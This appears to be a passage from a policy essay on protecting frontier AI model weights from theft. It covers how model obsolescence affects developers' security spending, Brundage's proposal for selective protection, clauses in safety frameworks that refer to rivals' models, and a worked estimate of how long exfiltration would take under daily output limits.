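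The delay caused by security work is harder to separate from ageing, because the same race that makes models obsolete also makes losing a week more damaging. Brundage describes companies that raise their security gradually and do as much as they think they can manage, which he does not expect to stop sophisticated state attackers. Some measures would also make a company lose people it needs. He considers it unworkable to require a security clearance from everyone, because many researchers at American developers are not citizens.

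Security testers found a way into Anthropic's messages on Slack. thezvi writes that OpenAI and Anthropic still do most of their work through Slack because nobody has had time to find something better. Messages are more likely to reveal methods than to contain weights, but this is a small example of how a company in a hurry puts off a change it might otherwise make.

The difficulty of securing weights could by itself explain much of the shortfall. Ladish notes that the United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter, and China still stole many of the plans by breaking into less secure companies in the supply chain and using them to reach others. A fighter's design stays valuable for decades, so the United States had a strong reason to protect it.

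In 2022, Lapsus$, a hacking group that Ladish only half-jokingly describes as teenagers, stole source code from Nvidia and Microsoft. It got into Nvidia by tricking people, without advanced hacking tools. Rich companies with long-lived secrets also have them stolen, so weak security at an AI developer does not show that it thinks its models will soon be worthless.

The limited evidence on changes over time also counts against a simple version of the descriptive claim. Ladish recalls that Anthropic's security team had two part-time members in 2022. By early 2024 it had a few dozen, and Anthropic planned to double that soon. The constant arrival of better models clearly did not stop Anthropic from spending more on security. But the company was growing quickly and its models were becoming more capable, so the team might have grown even faster if each model had lasted longer.

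### What happens to old weights

If ageing makes developers less protective of a model's weights, the effect should be easiest to see in models they no longer sell as their best. Elon Musk's company xAI fits this prediction well. It announced Grok-1 in November 2023 and published the weights a little over four months later, in March 2024, just before announcing a successor. It published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, a year after launch and six months after Grok 3 replaced it.

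A company that gives weights away has decided that they are no longer worth guarding. When xAI released Grok 2's weights in August 2025, people could already download stronger models, including DeepSeek's R1, so the release probably added little to what an attacker could do. But it doesn't show how well xAI guards its current model, because a developer may publish old weights for publicity and still protect the new ones heavily.

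Anthropic, by contrast, promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of future models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It said, among other reasons, that some users value particular models, that researchers can still learn from old ones, and that the models themselves might have interests that matter morally. The promise means Anthropic will always have old copies to protect, though it doesn't specify security levels.

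Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) also set stricter controls for more capable models. An Anthropic risk report covers protection at ASL-2 and ASL-3. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. The security part of ASL-3 was meant mainly to stop attackers without the resources of a state. In October 2025, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, under ASL-2.

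So the newer model officially needed less protection than the older one, the opposite of what we would expect if models needed less protection as they aged. The practical difference may have been small, since both models could be kept on the same guarded machines.

### Clauses about rivals' models

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each written safety policies under which other companies' models can affect their own precautions.

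The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that if a rival releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for the same kind of danger. It has to announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

It is unclear whether "safeguards" in the clause includes the protection of weights, which the policy usually calls security controls. The clause makes most sense for deployment. If another company's chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, OpenAI achieves less by blocking the same question. The case for relaxing weight security is weaker, because a state that wants to work in secret gains little from another company's chatbot unless it can also download the model.

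Google DeepMind's clause covers theft more directly. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security levels, based on RAND's, for the weights of models with particular dangerous abilities. It also said that some precautions do little for society unless all the relevant developers take them, and that whether Google adopted them might depend on whether others did. Of the three, Google comes closest to saying that rivals could lead it to reduce its security. Its reasoning is about harm to society rather than lost sales. If Google guards its model well, a thief can still steal an equally dangerous one from another developer.

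Meta's February 2025 framework puts a model in the highest risk category if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning one that people could not bring about without it. Meta restricts access to such a model and protects it against theft as far as the company considers technically feasible and commercially practicable. If an equally capable model were free to download, Meta's own would no longer be unique, and the limits on release and the security requirement might no longer apply.

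Developers revise these policies often, so the wording may have changed since 2025. In the 2025 versions, all three companies based their exceptions on marginal risk. None of the exceptions lets a developer relax security merely because a model has stopped making money.

### Brundage's selective protection

Brundage accepts that nobody can afford to protect every AI system against the most capable states. He would also give up on keeping most methods secret, because an employee can remember one and explain it in a sentence or two. He proposes concentrating on the weights of the most capable or sensitive models. Although some weights aren't worth guarding, he thinks developers still need the means to guard those that are.

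Weights are easier to protect than methods because they are huge files and few people need direct access to them. Most of a developer's researchers, like its customers, can use a model without having a copy of its weights. Brundage compares weights to the private keys that secure internet traffic. Billions of people rely on these keys every day, yet the most valuable ones are kept secure.

In his sketch, several people have to approve any transfer of weights out of a data centre. Equipment at both ends of every cable lets through only certain kinds of data, perhaps with a daily limit. Guards watch anyone who goes near the chips, and well-funded testers try repeatedly to break in. A company can tighten this protection for a sensitive model and relax it for an ordinary one.

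A daily limit works much better for some models than for others. Suppose a model has a trillion weights that take up two bytes each, or 2 terabytes in all, and a thief can disguise stolen data as 1% of the model's normal output. At about four bytes per token:

| Use of the model | Output per day | Stolen data per day | Time to steal the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular product, 2 trillion tokens a day | 8 terabytes | 80 gigabytes | 25 days |
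| Internal research, 10 billion tokens a day | 40 gigabytes | 0.4 gigabytes | Almost 14 years |

If 20 data centres shared the popular model's traffic equally and each had its own limit, a thief inside one of them would need 500 days to steal the weights. Newer models would probably have overtaken it by then, so fast ageing helps the defender here. A thief who can get round the limit, for instance by carrying out a disk, does not have to wait.

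Brundage singles out two technologies for shared investment, which governments and philanthropists could help fund. One is confidential computing, which is meant to protect data even while a chip is processing it. He reports that it did not yet work at the scale of a commercial model and had not been tested enough against serious attackers. The other is a set of free, well-documented designs that let employees use and adapt a model without being able to copy it.

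His proposal is a rough sketch, and he offers no proof that it would stop a leading state. Its strongest point is that a developer cannot build special chips and a secure data centre in the weeks after a test reveals a dangerous ability, although it can move a model to a less protected system in an afternoon.

### When a developer could relax

Brundage's idea and the evidence on how long old models stay dangerous suggest that a developer should guard a model most heavily from training until potential victims have adapted their defences or an open-weight model is equally dangerous. After that, ordinary commercial security would be enough, unless the old weights would help someone steal or rebuild a newer model.

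The developer has to apply the rule to each danger separately, as in this invented example:

| Danger | Open-weight model catches up | Defences have adapted | Reason for heavy protection ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Month 7 | Month 18 | Month 7 |
| Biological weapons | Month 20 | Month 60 | Month 20 |

The model needs heavy protection until month 20, because a single copy of the weights contains both abilities. A developer that tracked only the hacking ability would relax protection more than a year too early.

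The rule's weakness is that someone has to decide when defences have adapted. Hospitals and power companies update their systems at very different speeds, and the developer saves money by declaring their defences ready. An outside body such as AISI would be a better judge, at least of whether an open-weight model has caught up.

GPT-6 Astra clearly qualified for heavy protection as a new flagship in September 2026. OpenAI had rated it Critical for hacking, and Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, was far behind it at attacking browsers. OpenAI also had the most sales to lose at this point, so the argument from ageing supported guarding Astra best then. But a flagship is the hardest model to guard, because developers do not yet know how to serve customers at SL5. Until they do, a developer that follows the rule has to limit the release, delay it or knowingly accept weaker protection.

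The date a model is retired does not determine how much protection its weights need. Ordinary security is probably enough for GPT-5 already, provided that no newer model shares its base. Claude Mythos 5 would need heavy protection even if Anthropic withdrew it tomorrow, because Anthropic treats it as able to help people make biological or chemical weapons. It would need that protection until a free model could give the same help or defences had improved.

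Retired weights are cheap to guard. Anthropic could keep its promise to preserve them by storing a few encrypted copies offline, and could delete all other copies once its cloud partners had also stopped selling the model.

The rule and the argument from ageing differ most on unreleased models, which have no current sales to lose. Under the rule, GPT-6.1 Astra needed the strongest protection from the start of training, because a thief could have taken it before OpenAI finished testing the model's capabilities. An unreleased model should also be easier to guard than a flagship, since only employees use it and little data has to leave the building. A developer with no further use for the weights can delete them, but OpenAI reportedly planned to train later models on the same base.
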